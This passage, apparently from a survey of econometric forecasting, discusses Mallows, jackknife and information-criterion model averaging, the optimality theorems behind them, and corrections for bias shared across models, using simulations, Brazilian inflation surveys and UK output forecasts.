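| Large model | 380 | 5 | 40 | 420 |
| Average, 0.4 and 0.6 | 384.8 | 3.8 | 30.4 | 415.2 |

Subtracting nσ² = 400 gives estimated losses of 26, 20 and 15.2. The F-statistic for the three additional coefficients is 2.5, so the weight of 0.4 is the capped 1/F described earlier.

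Estimating σ² is a problem when every model is wrong, because bias in the largest model inflates the estimate, which raises the penalty on larger models and shifts weight to smaller ones. This does no harm if the omitted variable is unrelated to all the regressors, because it then affects the estimated coefficients just as extra noise would, and a higher penalty is appropriate.

### What the optimality theorem guarantees

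The expected criterion equals the expected loss plus a constant only for weights fixed in advance. A forecaster who searches for the lowest value will tend to land on weights for which the criterion happens to be too low. Hansen's 2007 theorem shows that this problem disappears in large samples under five conditions:

- The observations are independent, and the noise has the same variance everywhere.
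- The models are nested.
- The weights are multiples of 1/N, for some fixed whole number N.
- The noise has bounded moments of order 4(N + 1), which limits how often extreme values occur.
- The expected loss of even the best average, summed over the sample, grows without limit as n increases.

Then, if ŵ denotes the chosen weights, the ratio of L(ŵ) to the lowest L(w) among all permitted weights converges in probability to 1. The theorem does not limit the number of models.

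The last condition means that no model of fixed size is exact. For the series of uncorrelated regressors with squared coefficients of 1/j² and a noise variance of 1, the best single model with 100 observations has about 10 regressors and a summed loss of about 20. With 10,000 observations, it has about 100 regressors and a summed loss of about 200. The loss per observation falls, but the summed loss grows, and random errors in the criterion become small relative to it. If a model with five coefficients were exact, its summed loss would stay near 5 at every sample size, and the random errors would still matter.

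*On Asymptotic Optimality of Least Squares Model Averaging When True Model Is Included* (2024) examines pools that contain the true model. If the models have fixed sizes, Mallows averaging leaves weight on unnecessarily large models with positive probability, so the ratio does not converge to 1. In the two-model example, if the three additional coefficients are zero and the noise is normal, F exceeds 1 about 39 percent of the time in a large sample, and the larger model then keeps some weight. Replacing the 2 in the penalty with log n fixes this, because all the weight then moves to the true model. Using 2 does little practical harm, since estimating the three useless coefficients adds at most 3σ²/n to the forecast error. Mallows averaging is thus better suited to a pool in which every model is wrong than to one that contains the true model.

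The theorem compares the chosen average only with other averages of the same models. Suppose every model omits a variable that is independent of all the regressors and has a mean squared effect of 1. Every average then has a mean squared bias of at least 1. The omitted variable adds the same amount to the expected criterion whatever the weights are, so choosing weights by the criterion cannot detect or reduce this bias.

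A shared bias makes the guarantee easier to satisfy. If the best average has a loss of 0.02 per observation and the chosen one has a loss of 0.06, the ratio is 3. Adding a shared squared bias of 1 to both losses lowers the ratio to 1.04, although the chosen weights are no better than before. McAlinn and Takanashi therefore argue that an optimal average can still be improved on.

### Nested models, discrete weights and the size of the pool

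Hansen restricted the weights to multiples of 1/N for the proof and ignored this restriction in applications. The restriction to nested models is more serious, because the forecaster must order the regressors and because averages of nested models cannot cancel biases. Wan, Zhang and Zou (2010) removed both restrictions in *Least squares model averaging by Mallows criterion*. They proved that the weights are optimal when they can take any non-negative values summing to one and the models can contain any combination of regressors.

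The proof instead requires a ratio to go to zero. The numerator is the number of models times the sum of their expected losses, and the denominator is the square of the best average's expected loss. The pool therefore must not contain too many models or very bad ones.

*On optimality of Mallows model averaging* (Peng, Li and Yang, 2023) shows that, for nested models with coefficients of 1/j, the condition requires the number of models to grow more slowly than the cube root of n, while the number of regressors in the best single model grows with the square root. With 10,000 observations, the cube root is about 22. A model with 22 regressors has a mean squared bias of about 0.044, whereas the best single model, with 100 regressors, has a total error of about 0.020. An average that satisfies the condition can therefore be worse than one well-chosen model from outside the pool. The paper also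 shows that in this example, for any fixed N, the best average with discrete weights is worse than the best with continuous weights by at least a fixed percentage, however large the sample.

They then prove that neither restriction is necessary for nested models. If extreme noise is rare and the coefficients do not shrink too fast, Mallows averaging over all the nested models, with continuous weights, matches the best possible average in large samples. The proof covers coefficients of 1/j but not exponentially shrinking ones, for which averaging has little advantage over selecting one model anyway.

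When the pooled models are not nested, the results depend on what the forecaster knows about the regressors. If the forecaster roughly knows their order of importance, a nested average can do as well as the best average over all subsets. Without that knowledge, every method falls short of the best average. In *Mallows-type model averaging*, Peng (2025) measures the shortfall for p uncorrelated regressors with normal noise. As p increases, the worst-case ratio of any method's error to that of the best average grows at least as fast as 2 log p, which is about 9 for 100 regressors. Peng constructs a version of the criterion with a heavier penalty that attains this rate. The best average is a demanding standard because its weights depend on the true coefficients.

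Peng also gives bounds that hold at every sample size, for any pool of M models. If μ is bounded and the estimate of σ² is good enough, the expected loss per observation exceeds that of the best average by at most a constant times √(M/n). The constant is unknown, so a forecaster cannot use the bound to calculate the likely error in an application. The bound does show that every additional candidate makes the best weights harder to find, even though adding one cannot make the best average worse.

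### Jackknife averaging and unequal error variances

The Mallows penalty assumes that the noise has the same variance for every observation. Suppose a model has a single regressor x, which is standard normal, and the noise has variance x². The average noise variance is 1, so the Mallows penalty for the slope is 2. But the noise is largest at extreme values of x, which have the most influence on the slope. Least squares therefore fits three times as much noise as the penalty assumes, and the correct penalty is 6.

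In *Jackknife model averaging*, Hansen and Racine (2012) avoid the penalty. They leave out one observation, estimate each model on the rest, and predict the missing outcome. After repeating this for every observation, they choose the weights that minimise the sum of the model average's squared prediction errors. The noise in an omitted observation cannot affect the coefficients used to predict that observation's outcome, so the fit is not artificially good, whatever the variances are. The matrix that replaces P(w) has zeros on its diagonal, so the term that made a penalty necessary has an expected value of zero.

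The forecaster needs to run only one regression per model, rather than n, because the leave-one-out error for observation i equals the ordinary residual divided by 1 − h_i. Here h_i is the i-th diagonal element of the projection matrix and measures how strongly the observed outcome affects its own fitted value. The forecaster then finds the weights by quadratic programming, as before.

Hansen and Racine prove an optimality theorem like Hansen's, which is also relative to the models in the pool and requires that none of them is exact. It allows unequal variances and non-nested models, but restricts how many models of each size the pool may contain. The proof assumes discrete weights and independent observations. Zhang, Wan and Zou (2013), in *Model averaging by jackknife criterion in models with dependent data*, study dependent observations, the case that matters for most economic forecasts.

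In Hansen and Racine's simulations with 25 to 100 observations, jackknife averaging was slightly more accurate than Mallows averaging when the variances were equal, and clearly more accurate when the variances differed. Hansen and Racine also predicted the logarithm of hourly earnings for 526 American workers in 1976. In each of 1,000 random splits, they estimated the models on part of the data and tested them on the rest. One pool had eleven models, ranging from regressions on a single variable to one with 64 coefficients. The table gives the median squared prediction error relative to that of jackknife averaging.

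| Observations for estimation | Mallows averaging | Selection by AIC | Selection by BIC | Selection by cross-validation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 4.46 | 1.20 | 1.00 | 0.98 |
| 200 | 1.11 | 1.02 | 1.01 | 1.00 |
| 300 | 1.04 | 1.02 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 500 | 0.99 | 1.03 | 1.00 | 1.01 |

Mallows averaging probably failed with 100 observations because of its estimate of σ². The largest model used 64 of the 100 degrees of freedom, leaving only 36 for the estimate. In another pool, whose largest model had 30 coefficients, Mallows averaging was at most 1 percent worse than jackknife averaging. The results in the table also weaken the case for jackknife averaging, since selecting one model by cross-validation predicted about as well.

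Leave-one-out errors already penalise large models, as an application to economic growth in 74 countries shows. *Frequentist Model Averaging with Nash Bargaining* (Arvanitis, Pinar and colleagues, 2025) applied the Mallows and jackknife criteria to nine nested models, with penalties close to zero. The Mallows criterion then reduces to the residual sum of squares, and it put all the weight on the largest model. The jackknife criterion, which uses leave-one-out errors, split the weight between the two smallest models, with 0.53 on one and 0.47 on the other.

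### Weights from AIC, BIC and Bayesian averaging

Other common methods score each model separately and give it a weight proportional to exp(−score/2). The score is usually the Akaike information criterion (AIC), n log(RSS/n) + 2k, or the Bayesian information criterion (BIC), n log(RSS/n) + k log n. BIC weights approximate those of Bayesian model averaging when the forecaster starts with equal probabilities for the models and vague beliefs about their coefficients.

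These methods can give very different weights. In the two-model example, the small model gets a weight of 0.40 from the Mallows criterion, 0.31 from AIC and 0.96 from BIC. The BIC weight is so high because, with 100 observations, BIC penalizes each additional coefficient by 4.6 points, compared with 2 for AIC.

Hansen's lecture notes *Model Averaging* (2019) report that AIC weights perform very well in simulations but that Hansen had seen no formal justification for them.

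Bayesian averaging assumes that one candidate model is true. When none is, its weights do not converge to those of the best average. The effect of fit on the difference between two models' scores grows in proportion to the sample size n, while the penalties grow only with log n. In a large sample, nearly all the weight therefore goes to the model with the smallest residual variance, even if averaging it with a worse model would cancel much of its bias.

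The earlier w-model and z-model show how much this can worsen a forecast. With a correlation of 0.75, their error variances are 0.60 and 1.14. If the residual variances match these values in a sample of only 20 observations, AIC and BIC give the z-model the same weight, about 0.0015, because the models have the same number of coefficients. The forecast is then practically that of the w-model. In large samples, by contrast, the Mallows weights tend to the best weights, 0.61 and 0.39, which reduce the MSFE to 0.24. The exponential weights miss this gain because they depend on each model's own fit and ignore how the models' errors are related. The Mallows and jackknife criteria account for this relationship by using the products of the models' residuals.

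Bayesian weights can still be better in small samples where a small model is nearly adequate. Hansen's 2007 simulations used infinitely many regressors with shrinking coefficients, so every model was wrong. Mallows averaging had the lowest error in most cases, and often beat the best single model. BIC weights did better than Mallows averaging when the sample was small and the regressors explained little, and much better with 50 observations and rapidly shrinking coefficients. Their relative performance worsened as the sample grew.

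### A comparison of eleven methods

Hansen's 2008 paper compares eleven ways of choosing or combining forecasts, using 20,000 simulated samples of 200 observations for each setting. In the first design, the outcome depends on an intercept and 12 regressors. Hansen uses eight patterns of coefficients and varies R², the share of the variance that the regressors explain, from 0.1 to 0.9. The pool contains 13 nested regressions with 0 to 12 regressors. In the second design, the outcome is a moving average (a weighted sum of current and past shocks), and the pool contains autoregressions with 0 to 12 lags.

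Hansen judged each method by its regret, the difference between its MSFE and that of the best of the eleven methods in the same setting. The table shows the largest regret over all settings. The units are σ²/n, so a regret of 20 equals 10 percent of the noise variance.

| Method | Regression design | Moving-average design |
|---|---|---|
| Equal weights | 146.0 | 100.0 |
| Median forecast | 145.0 | 3.3 |
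| Weights inverse to past error variance (Bates–Granger) | 70.0 | 3.0 |
| Regression of outcomes on forecasts (Granger–Ramanathan) | 37.1 | 31.2 |
| Selection by BIC | 20.1 | 4.1 |
| BIC weights | 14.8 | 2.7 |
| Selection by past forecast errors | 8.0 | 3.5 |
| Selection by AIC | 6.8 | 2.7 |
| Granger–Ramanathan, non-negative weights summing to one | 4.0 | 3.3 |
| AIC weights | 3.9 | 1.4 |
| Mallows averaging | 2.6 | 1.0 |

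The largest regret for Mallows averaging (its MSFE minus the best method's) was only 1.3 percent of the noise variance. For equal weights it was 73 percent, because the pool always includes models with few or no regressors, which forecast very badly when the regressors explain most of the variation in the outcome. Restricting the Granger–Ramanathan weights cut their largest regret by about nine tenths in both designs, so much of the regret from regression weights comes from letting them vary too freely.

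Mallows averaging had a low maximum regret, but BIC weights and Bates–Granger weights each had the lowest MSFE in some settings. Regret depends on which methods and settings the comparison includes, and its maximum may come from a setting the forecaster considers unlikely.

The simulations only partly test the case in which every model is wrong. In the first design, the largest regression is correct, but Hansen repeated the design with at most six regressors per model and reports qualitatively the same results. In the second design, the shock from k periods ago has coefficient (1 + k)^α β^k, with α equal to 0, 0.25, 0.5 or 1. When α is 0 or 1, the process is exactly an autoregression with one or two lags, which the pool contains. Every autoregression is an approximation only when α is 0.25 or 0.5. All the processes are stable over time, which favours methods that estimate weights from past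 data.

### Where the weights settle when every model omits a relevant variable

The residual sum of squares grows in proportion to the sample size n, while the usual penalty stays fixed, so the penalty eventually stops mattering and the weights approach those that minimise the average's mean squared bias. Fang and Liu (2020), in *Limit of the optimal weight in least squares model averaging with non-nested models*, derive this limit for pools in which all the models may be too small. Arvanitis and colleagues derive it for nested models that all omit a relevant regressor.

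With nested models and a large sample, the largest model gets all the weight if each added regressor reduces the bias. Averaging then does not protect against misspecification, because the pooled forecast has the same bias as the largest model. A regressor with no effect of its own can still reduce the bias by acting as a proxy for the omitted variable.

Models that omit different variables can both keep some weight. Suppose a third variable v, with an effect of 1, is missing from both the w-model and the z-model. If v is independent of w and z, the limiting weights remain 0.61 and 0.39, and the whole effect of v remains as bias. If v equals 0.5w plus an independent part, the w-model captures some of the missing effect, and its weight rises to 0.72. No choice of weights removes the bias from the independent part of v.

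In *A General Framework for Frequentist Model Averaging*, Mitra, Lian and colleagues (2018) obtain a related result for estimators in general, without assuming that omitted effects shrink as the sample grows. With fixed weights, the average is approximately normal in large samples, centred on the true value plus the weighted average of the models' biases. They choose weights by minimising an estimate of the mean squared error that includes this bias.

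Arvanitis and colleagues also show that a penalty that grows in proportion to the sample size n still influences the weights in the limit, while one that grows faster gives the smallest model all the weight. Heavy penalties help to find a correct model when the pool contains one, but when every model is wrong, they can keep weight on small models even though larger ones would have less bias.

In their simulations, which illustrate the danger, every model omitted two relevant regressors. The Mallows penalty for each coefficient was 0.01n times the estimated noise variance, so the multiplier was 1 with 100 observations and 4 with 400, instead of the usual 2. The table gives results from 500 samples for one set of coefficients with equal noise variances. Each error or bias figure summarises all the estimated coefficients.

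| Method | Squared error, n = 100 | Bias, n = 100 | Squared error, n = 400 | Bias, n = 400 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal weights | 8.48 | 0.60 | 2.04 | 0.38 |
| Mallows averaging | 6.94 | 0.86 | 2.03 | 1.03 |
| Jackknife averaging | 6.24 | 0.86 | 1.82 | 0.60 |
| Minimising the larger of the two criteria | 6.24 | 0.86 | 1.71 | 0.76 |
| Nash bargaining between the two criteria | 6.16 | 0.85 | 2.06 | 1.06 |

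Increasing the sample from 100 to 400 observations reduced the squared errors of all the methods, but the bias of Mallows averaging increased, as expected from its growing penalty. Arvanitis and colleagues used a more slowly growing penalty for jackknife averaging, which was more accurate than Mallows averaging in all six misspecified designs at both sample sizes. Their Nash method chooses weights that improve on both criteria, as if two parties were bargaining. It was the most accurate method in all six designs with 100 observations but less accurate than Mallows averaging in all six with 400.

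These results do not show how the methods rank for forecasting, because a model with biased coefficients can forecast well and the simulations did not use the standard Mallows penalty.

### Forecasts several periods ahead

The standard criteria also need changing when the forecast is for more than one period ahead. Suppose a forecaster predicts growth over the next four quarters and makes a new forecast every quarter. Two successive forecasts overlap by three quarters, and unexpected events in those quarters affect both errors, so the errors tend to have the same sign. If the regressors also move slowly, least squares can easily attribute a run of similar errors to the regressors. Each coefficient then fits more noise than the Mallows penalty allows for.

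Hansen (2010), in *Multi-Step Forecast Model Selection*, calculates the correct penalty. In a simple case, each regressor is independent of the errors and has a correlation of ρ^j with its own value j periods earlier, and a forecast error h periods ahead is the sum of h equally important shocks. The number of coefficients k in the penalty should then be replaced by

k[1 + 2 Σ ρ^j (1 − j/h)], with j running from 1 to h − 1

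For forecasts four quarters ahead, the penalty should be about 2.1 times the usual one if ρ is 0.5 and 3.5 times if ρ is 0.9. This multiple approaches h as ρ approaches 1. The small model in the earlier two-model example had a weight of 0.4. If those forecasts were four quarters ahead and the three additional regressors had a ρ of 0.5, its corrected weight would be about 0.8. If ρ were 0.9, the corrected weight would be 1.

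Leave-one-out errors have the same defect, because the neighbouring observations share shocks with the one left out. For forecasts h periods ahead, Hansen recommends also leaving out every observation less than h periods away. In a four-quarter forecast, each quarter's error then comes from coefficients estimated without that quarter or the three on either side. The chosen weights are those that minimise the squared errors, as in jackknife averaging.

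Hansen tested this in simulations with 50 observations, averaging a full regression with a forecast of zero. With eight regressors, a ρ of 0.9 for the persistent ones and a four-period horizon, the modified jackknife had the lowest MSFE at every effect size. It also had the lowest MSFE in simulations of a first-order autoregression at horizons of 4, 8 and 12 periods, except at the four-period horizon when the series was highly persistent. The paper is preliminary and only sketches its proofs. They show that the modified criterion is approximately unbiased, but not that the resulting weights are optimal.

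## Can a bias shared by all the models be corrected?

Averaging cannot remove an error that every model makes. Suppose each of M forecasts is too low by 3 on average in every situation. If the weights sum to one, the pooled forecast is too low by 3(w₁ + … + w_M) = 3, even if some weights are negative. The forecaster has to add a constant 3 to the pooled forecast, because weights that sum to 1.1 would raise a forecast of 30 by 3 but a forecast of 10 by only 1.

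Past errors can show how large the constant correction to the forecast should be. This works only for average bias, because a conditional bias that averages zero does not show up in the average past error.

Least squares with an intercept already makes the errors average zero in the estimation sample. A shared constant bias is therefore more likely in models without intercepts, in forecasts made after the estimation sample ends, and in surveys. *Microfounded Forecasting* (Gaglianone and Issler, 2014) lists reasons why survey respondents might be biased, such as concern for their reputation or a greater loss from errors in one direction than in the other.

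### A constant in the combining regression

In 1984, Granger and Ramanathan proposed regressing past outcomes on the forecasts and a constant. With two forecasts and weights that sum to one, the regression is

y = δ + αf₁ + (1 − α)f₂ + error

Least squares chooses δ so that the residuals average zero, which means that

δ = α × (average error of f₁) + (1 − α) × (average error of f₂)

Hendry and Clements point out that adding a constant is equivalent to correcting each forecast for its own average error and then combining the corrected forecasts. The constant therefore removes average biases whether or not the models share them.

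Adding a constant also changes the weights, which then only have to reduce the variation of the errors around their averages. Without one, the best weighting may give extra weight to a poor forecast simply because it is too low on average while the others are too high.

A forecaster can also correct a single forecast for its average error, so Hendry and Clements argue that a combination with a constant should have to beat the corrected individual forecasts. They note that most comparisons use the uncorrected ones, so the combination's measured advantage includes a gain that is available without combining.

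Granger and Ramanathan also wanted to drop the requirement that the weights sum to one. Clemen (1986), in *Linear constraints and the efficiency of combined forecasts*, replied that restrictions can improve forecasts by making the estimates more efficient, and found that they slightly improved forecasts of gross national product.

### The bias-corrected average forecast

Issler and Lima (2009), in *A panel data approach to economic forecasting*, keep equal weights and estimate only the constant. Their method starts by splitting each forecast into three parts:

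forecast i = μ + kᵢ + εᵢ

Here μ is the conditional mean, kᵢ is the amount by which forecaster or model i is too high on average, and εᵢ is the rest of that forecast's deviation from μ in the current period. The outcome is μ + e, so the forecast error is e − kᵢ − εᵢ.

Averaging treats the three parts of the error differently. The noise e is the same for every forecast, so it remains in full. The εᵢ's shrink toward zero as the number of forecasts grows, provided they are not too closely related. The kᵢ's average to some number B, which does not shrink. Issler, Rodrigues and Burjack (2012), in *Using Common Features to Understand the Behavior of Metal-Commodity Prices*, describe how to estimate and remove it:

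1. Estimate the models on the first part of the data.
2. Use them to forecast a second part, the training sample, and calculate how far each forecast is too high on average.
3. Average these figures over all the models to estimate B.
4. In the last part of the data, subtract the estimate of B from the equally weighted average forecast.

Issler and Lima also provide a test of whether B is zero, in which case the plain average needs no correction.

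They prove that the corrected average converges to the conditional mean, so in the limit no forecast has a lower MSFE. They let the number of periods go to infinity first, which makes the estimated biases exact, and then the number of forecasts, which eliminates the εᵢ's. The proof assumes the series is stationary and each kᵢ is constant over time.

The assumption about the εᵢ's is the hardest for misspecified regressions to satisfy. If every model omits the same zero-mean variable, unrelated to the regressors, every εᵢ includes its effect, and the corrected average converges to the conditional mean without that effect. The theorem therefore applies when the models' omissions are varied enough for their effects to cancel, apart from a constant.

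Nested models can violate this assumption because their errors are similar. Issler and colleagues show that a pool may contain families of nested models as long as the number of families grows with the size of the pool. A pool of a hundred models would fit this pattern if it had ten families of ten, but not if all the models belonged to one family.

### Results from Brazilian inflation surveys

Issler and Lima tested the method on a well-known survey and called the results promising. A later paper, *Applying a Microfounded-Forecasting Approach to Predict Brazilian Inflation* (Gaglianone, Issler and Matos, 2016), used monthly forecasts of inflation over the next 12 months from about 1,500 consumers and just under 100 professional forecasters. Between 2006 and 2014, consumers' forecasts were too high by 2.01 percentage points on average, and the professionals' were too low by 0.68. Consumers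 in every income and education group predicted too much inflation, so averaging over more of them could not have removed the bias.

The table gives the MSFEs for the last 60 months of the data. The average error is the mean of the outcome minus the forecast over the full period, and the corrections use only data available when each forecast was made.

| Group | Average error | Plain average | Corrected for constant bias | Corrected for constant and slope |
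|---|---|---|---|---|
| Professionals | 0.68 | 1.28 | 0.62 | 0.59 |
| All consumers | −2.01 | 3.41 | 1.03 | 0.76 |
| Lowest-income consumers | −3.41 | 11.85 | 1.15 | 0.74 |
| Highest-income consumers | −1.33 | 1.52 | 1.31 | 0.79 |

Correcting for a constant bias halved the professionals' MSFE and reduced the consumers' by 70 percent. It made the lowest-income group, whose raw forecasts were by far the worst, about as accurate as consumers in general. One would expect this if the groups have similar information but different constant errors.

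The correction helped much less for the highest-income group. The group's MSFE of 1.52 in the last five years implies an average error of at most 1.23 points, compared with 1.33 for the full period. The bias had therefore shrunk, so a correction based on earlier errors was too large.

The last column comes from an extension by Gaglianone and Issler, who allow forecasts to respond too strongly or too weakly to changes in the conditional mean, μ. They model the average forecast as a constant plus a slope times μ, estimate both, and solve for μ. For all consumers, the estimated slope was 1.34, so their average forecast moved by 1.34 points for each one-point change in μ. The extension improved every forecast in the table, though only slightly for the professionals.

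These gains are large, but they come from 60 monthly forecasts of annual inflation, which include only five non-overlapping one-year periods. The forecasts also cover only one country, in a period when the direction of each group's bias was fairly stable.

Gaglianone and colleagues also tried Granger and Ramanathan's regression, using the consumers' average, the professionals' average and a constant. Its MSFE was 0.92, much lower than the 2.34 of a simple autoregression but higher than that of the professionals' forecast with a constant correction. The estimates were unstable. When the weights had to sum to one, the full sample gave weights of −0.70 for consumers and 1.70 for professionals, with a constant of 2.58. The formula for δ gives the same constant apart from rounding, −0.70 × (−2.01) + 1.70 × 0.68 = 2.56. In the last five years alone, the weights were 0.08 and 0.92 and the constant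 was 0.65. Because the constant depends on the weights, errors in estimating the weights also distort the bias correction.

### Does a common constant improve Mallows averaging?

McAlinn and Takanashi apply the same idea to averages of least-squares models. In their mean-shift Mallows average, they add a constant α to the pooled forecast and choose α and the weights together by minimising the Mallows criterion. The constant is meant to remove "location bias", which arises when the omitted term has a nonzero mean. They argue that ordinary averaging must trade off this bias against its other errors because the same weights control both.

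Whether the constant has any effect depends on whether the models have intercepts. For given weights, let rᵢ be the residual of the averaged model for observation i. With α included, the sum of squared residuals is

Σ(rᵢ − α)² = Σrᵢ² − 2αΣrᵢ + nα²

The best α is the average of the residuals rᵢ. The residuals of a least-squares model with an intercept sum to zero, so the residuals of any average of such models, with weights summing to one, also sum to zero. The best α is therefore zero for every choice of weights, and the method selects the same weights and produces the same forecast as ordinary Mallows averaging, at any sample size and however large the mean of the omitted term.

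McAlinn and Takanashi give each model its own intercept in their theoretical discussion. They observe that the average of these intercepts usually differs from the correct constant, and they treat the difference as location bias. But an intercept can differ from the true one without biasing the forecasts on average. Suppose μ = 1 + 2x and x averages 3. A model with only a constant forecasts 7, and the full model forecasts 1 + 2x, so their equally weighted average is 4 + x. Its intercept is too high by 3 and its slope is too low by 1, and these errors cancel when x is 3. Lowering the intercept to 1 would make the forecasts too low by 3 on average.

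They also show that including α can never raise the minimised criterion. This is true of any additional parameter, even a useless one, because the forecaster could set it to zero. The result is therefore not evidence that including α improves forecasts.

The remaining evidence is a simulation with 50 to 1,000 observations and 1,000 repetitions. The mean-shift average had a lower expected squared error than ordinary Mallows averaging in every case reported. McAlinn and Takanashi describe all the regressors as standard normal variables and do not mention a constant, so the simulated models appear to have no intercepts. Such models would forecast too low on average, because the omitted terms are exponentials of standard normal variables, which average 1.65, multiplied by positive coefficients. The reported gains also imply that intercepts were missing, because the two methods would have given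 identical forecasts if all the models had included them.

The simulation shows that leaving out the intercept makes forecasts worse when the omitted term has a positive mean. It does not show an improvement over Mallows averaging as forecasters normally use it, with a constant in every model. McAlinn and Takanashi note that the methods are equivalent when the omitted term averages zero, but they are also equivalent under much broader conditions.

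A common constant can still help when the pooled forecasts' errors have a non-zero average in the data used to choose the weights. This can happen when a model has no intercept for theoretical reasons, or when it is fitted to the logarithm of the outcome, so that its residuals average zero in logarithms but not after conversion to the original units. It can also happen when the forecasts were made before the outcome was known, even if the models have intercepts.

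### Why pooling worked for UK output

The last two of these conditions hold in an example that Bates and Granger used in 1969 to show the benefits of combining. They forecast an index of output in the UK gas, electricity and water industries with a linear trend and an exponential trend. Hendry and Clements repeated the exercise for 1950 to 1965, estimating both trends for each forecast on data up to the previous year.

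Actual output grew faster than the linear trend and, for most of the period, more slowly than the exponential one. On average, the linear forecasts were 2.1 index points too low and the exponential forecasts were 1.1 points too high. Hendry and Clements combined them with weights of 0.16 on the linear forecast and 0.84 on the exponential one.

The table splits each sum of squared errors over the 16 forecasts into 16 times the square of the average error and a remainder that measures variation around the average. The last column gives the sum of squared errors after the forecaster adds the average of all earlier errors to each new forecast.

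| Forecast | Sum of squared errors | Due to average error | Remainder | Sum after correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear trend | 263.3 | 72 | 191 | 211.9 |
| Exponential trend | 84.4 | 20 | 65 | 77.0 |
| Combination | 78.8 | 6 | 73 | 86 |

The combination had a smaller sum of squared errors than the exponential trend only because its average error was closer to zero. Adding the linear forecasts reduced the part of the sum due to the average error from 20 to 6, but raised the remainder from 65 to 73.

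A forecaster could have done as well without the linear trend. Correcting the exponential forecasts for their own past errors reduced their sum of squared errors to 77.0, slightly below the combination's 78.8. Once both forecasts were corrected, every combination with positive weights did worse than the exponential trend alone. With hindsight, the best weight on the corrected linear forecast was −0.22, which gave a sum of 72.6.

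Adding a constant to the combination, estimated from all 16 years, lowers the sum to 60.1. The weights are then −0.23 and 1.23, which Hendry and Clements call difficult to interpret. Most of the improvement also comes from the constant, since subtracting the exponential trend's average error over the full period would alone reduce its sum to 65.

The difference between 78.8 and 77.0 is too small to show that correction is better than combination in general. But the comparison favors the combination, because its weights are based on all 16 errors, while the correction uses only earlier ones. Equal weights would have given a sum of about 110, which is worse than the exponential trend alone.

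Combining still protects against choosing the worse trend. Correcting the linear trend in the same way would have left a sum of 211.9. The linear trend's errors became large and positive in the 1960s, reaching 8.8 in 1963, and the correction adjusted too slowly because it averaged in all the small errors of the 1950s.

Both trends forecast better if the forecaster starts from the latest actual value and adds the average past change, or the average past growth rate for the exponential trend. Past errors in the level of output then no longer carry over into the forecast. The sum of squared errors falls to 73.9 for the linear trend and 59.0 for the exponential trend, and Hendry and Clements report that the exponential version beats any combination. In this example, pooling only partly corrected for the badly specified trends, and each trend had a better remedy of its own.

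### The cost of estimating a correction

Estimating a correction adds variance, just as estimating a weak predictor's coefficient does. If the pooled forecast has a constant bias B and its errors vary independently around B with variance s², a correction based on the average of R past errors removes B² from the MSFE and adds s²/R. It is worthwhile only if

|B| > s/√R

If s is 2, the bias must exceed 0.5 for a correction based on 16 past errors to help, and 1 for a correction based on four. In the UK series, the first corrections relied on one or two errors and made the exponential forecasts for 1951 and 1952 worse.

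A long record of past errors makes the bias estimate more precise but slower to adapt. The forecaster can instead rely on the latest error alone. Liu and Vasnev (2026), in *Corrected Forecast Combinations*, propose adding about half of the pooled forecast's last error to the next forecast. They apply this to the airline forecasts that Bates and Granger used as their first example. The better of the two forecasts had an MSFE of 188. Averaging them reduced it to 150, and the correction reduced it further to 103.

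This correction works when errors persist from one period to the next. In the airline data, the average forecast was too high in each of the seven months from June to December, even though its errors for the whole year averaged only −3.5. Correcting every forecast by that yearly average, which is known only in hindsight, would have lowered the MSFE only to 138. The correction did harm when the bias changed direction. The average forecast for April was too low by 20, so the correction raised the May forecast by 10 and changed its error from −3 to −13.

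If successive errors average zero and have a correlation of ρ, adding half of the last error to the next forecast multiplies the MSFE by 1.25 − ρ. This helps only if ρ is above 0.25, and it raises the MSFE by 25 percent if the errors are uncorrelated. The airline errors had a correlation of about 0.54. Liu and Vasnev also found that a coefficient near 0.5 often improved the average forecast in the US Survey of Professional Forecasters. The benefit largely disappeared for forecasts four quarters ahead, because the latest known error is then a year old.

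Liu and Vasnev prove that adding a forecast's expected error, given everything known at the time, to the forecast can never raise the MSFE. However, forecasters have to estimate that expectation, and Liu and Vasnev acknowledge that estimation error can cancel the gain.

The estimate of the bias can also be precise but out of date. From 1950 to 1961, the exponential forecasts of UK output were too high by 1.8 on average, and correcting them reduced the sum of squared errors from 73 to 44. From 1962 to 1965, they were too low by 0.9 on average. The correction still lowered them because most of the past errors came from the earlier period, so the sum of squared errors rose from 12 to 32.

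## What happens when the omitted term changes after the models are estimated?

A model that omits a variable may forecast correctly on average for years, then start to forecast too low every time because the variable's mean has risen. Economists call a sudden change in a variable's mean a location shift. Hendry and Clements suspect that location shifts explain more of pooling's practical success than biases that offset each other when conditions are stable.

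### Why a harmless omission becomes a systematic error

Their analysis uses the same outcome as before, y = β₁w + β₂z + e, and the same w-model and z-model, each of which omits the other's variable. Both variables have a mean of zero in the estimation period. In the forecast period, the mean of z rises by τ. The effects of w and z on y stay the same, as do the variances and covariance of the two variables.

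By the omitted-variable formula, the w-model's slope tends to β₁ + β₂d, where d = cov(w, z)/var(w). Its forecast therefore includes the effect of the value of z that usually accompanies the current w. After the shift, z is on average τ higher than that value, so the forecast is too low by β₂τ on average.

The z-model becomes biased too, even though it includes the variable that shifted. Its slope tends to β₂ + β₁g, where g = cov(w, z)/var(z), because in the sample a z higher by one unit came with a w higher by g units. When z rises by τ, the forecast rises by (β₂ + β₁g)τ. The outcome rises by only β₂τ, because w has not moved. The average biases, measured as outcome minus forecast, are therefore:

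- w-model: β₂τ
- z-model: −β₁gτ
- equal average: ½(β₂ − β₁g)τ

The biases that averaged zero before the shift are still there, so each MSFE rises by the square of the new average bias.

A regression on both variables would have no bias after this shift, because neither coefficient includes the effect of an omitted variable. Hendry and Clements therefore expect pooling the information in one regression to do better than pooling the forecasts when a regressor shifts, but not when the equation for y changes.

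The w-model is also unbiased if w and z move together as they did in the sample. If the mean of w rises by υ and the mean of z rises by τ, the w-model's bias becomes β₂(τ − dυ), which is zero when τ = dυ.

### Simulations of a shift in z

Hendry and Clements simulated 50,000 samples of 20 observations, with the same effects, noise variance and standard deviations (1.5 for w and 1 for z) as in the stable case. They then raised the mean of z by one standard deviation.

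| Correlation of w and z | Forecast | Average bias | MSFE |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.75 | w-model | 1.00 | 1.64 |
| 0.75 | z-model | −1.12 | 2.52 |
| 0.75 | Equal average | −0.06 | 0.31 |
| −0.75 | w-model | 1.01 | 1.64 |
| −0.75 | z-model | 1.13 | 2.54 |
| −0.75 | Equal average | 1.07 | 1.94 |

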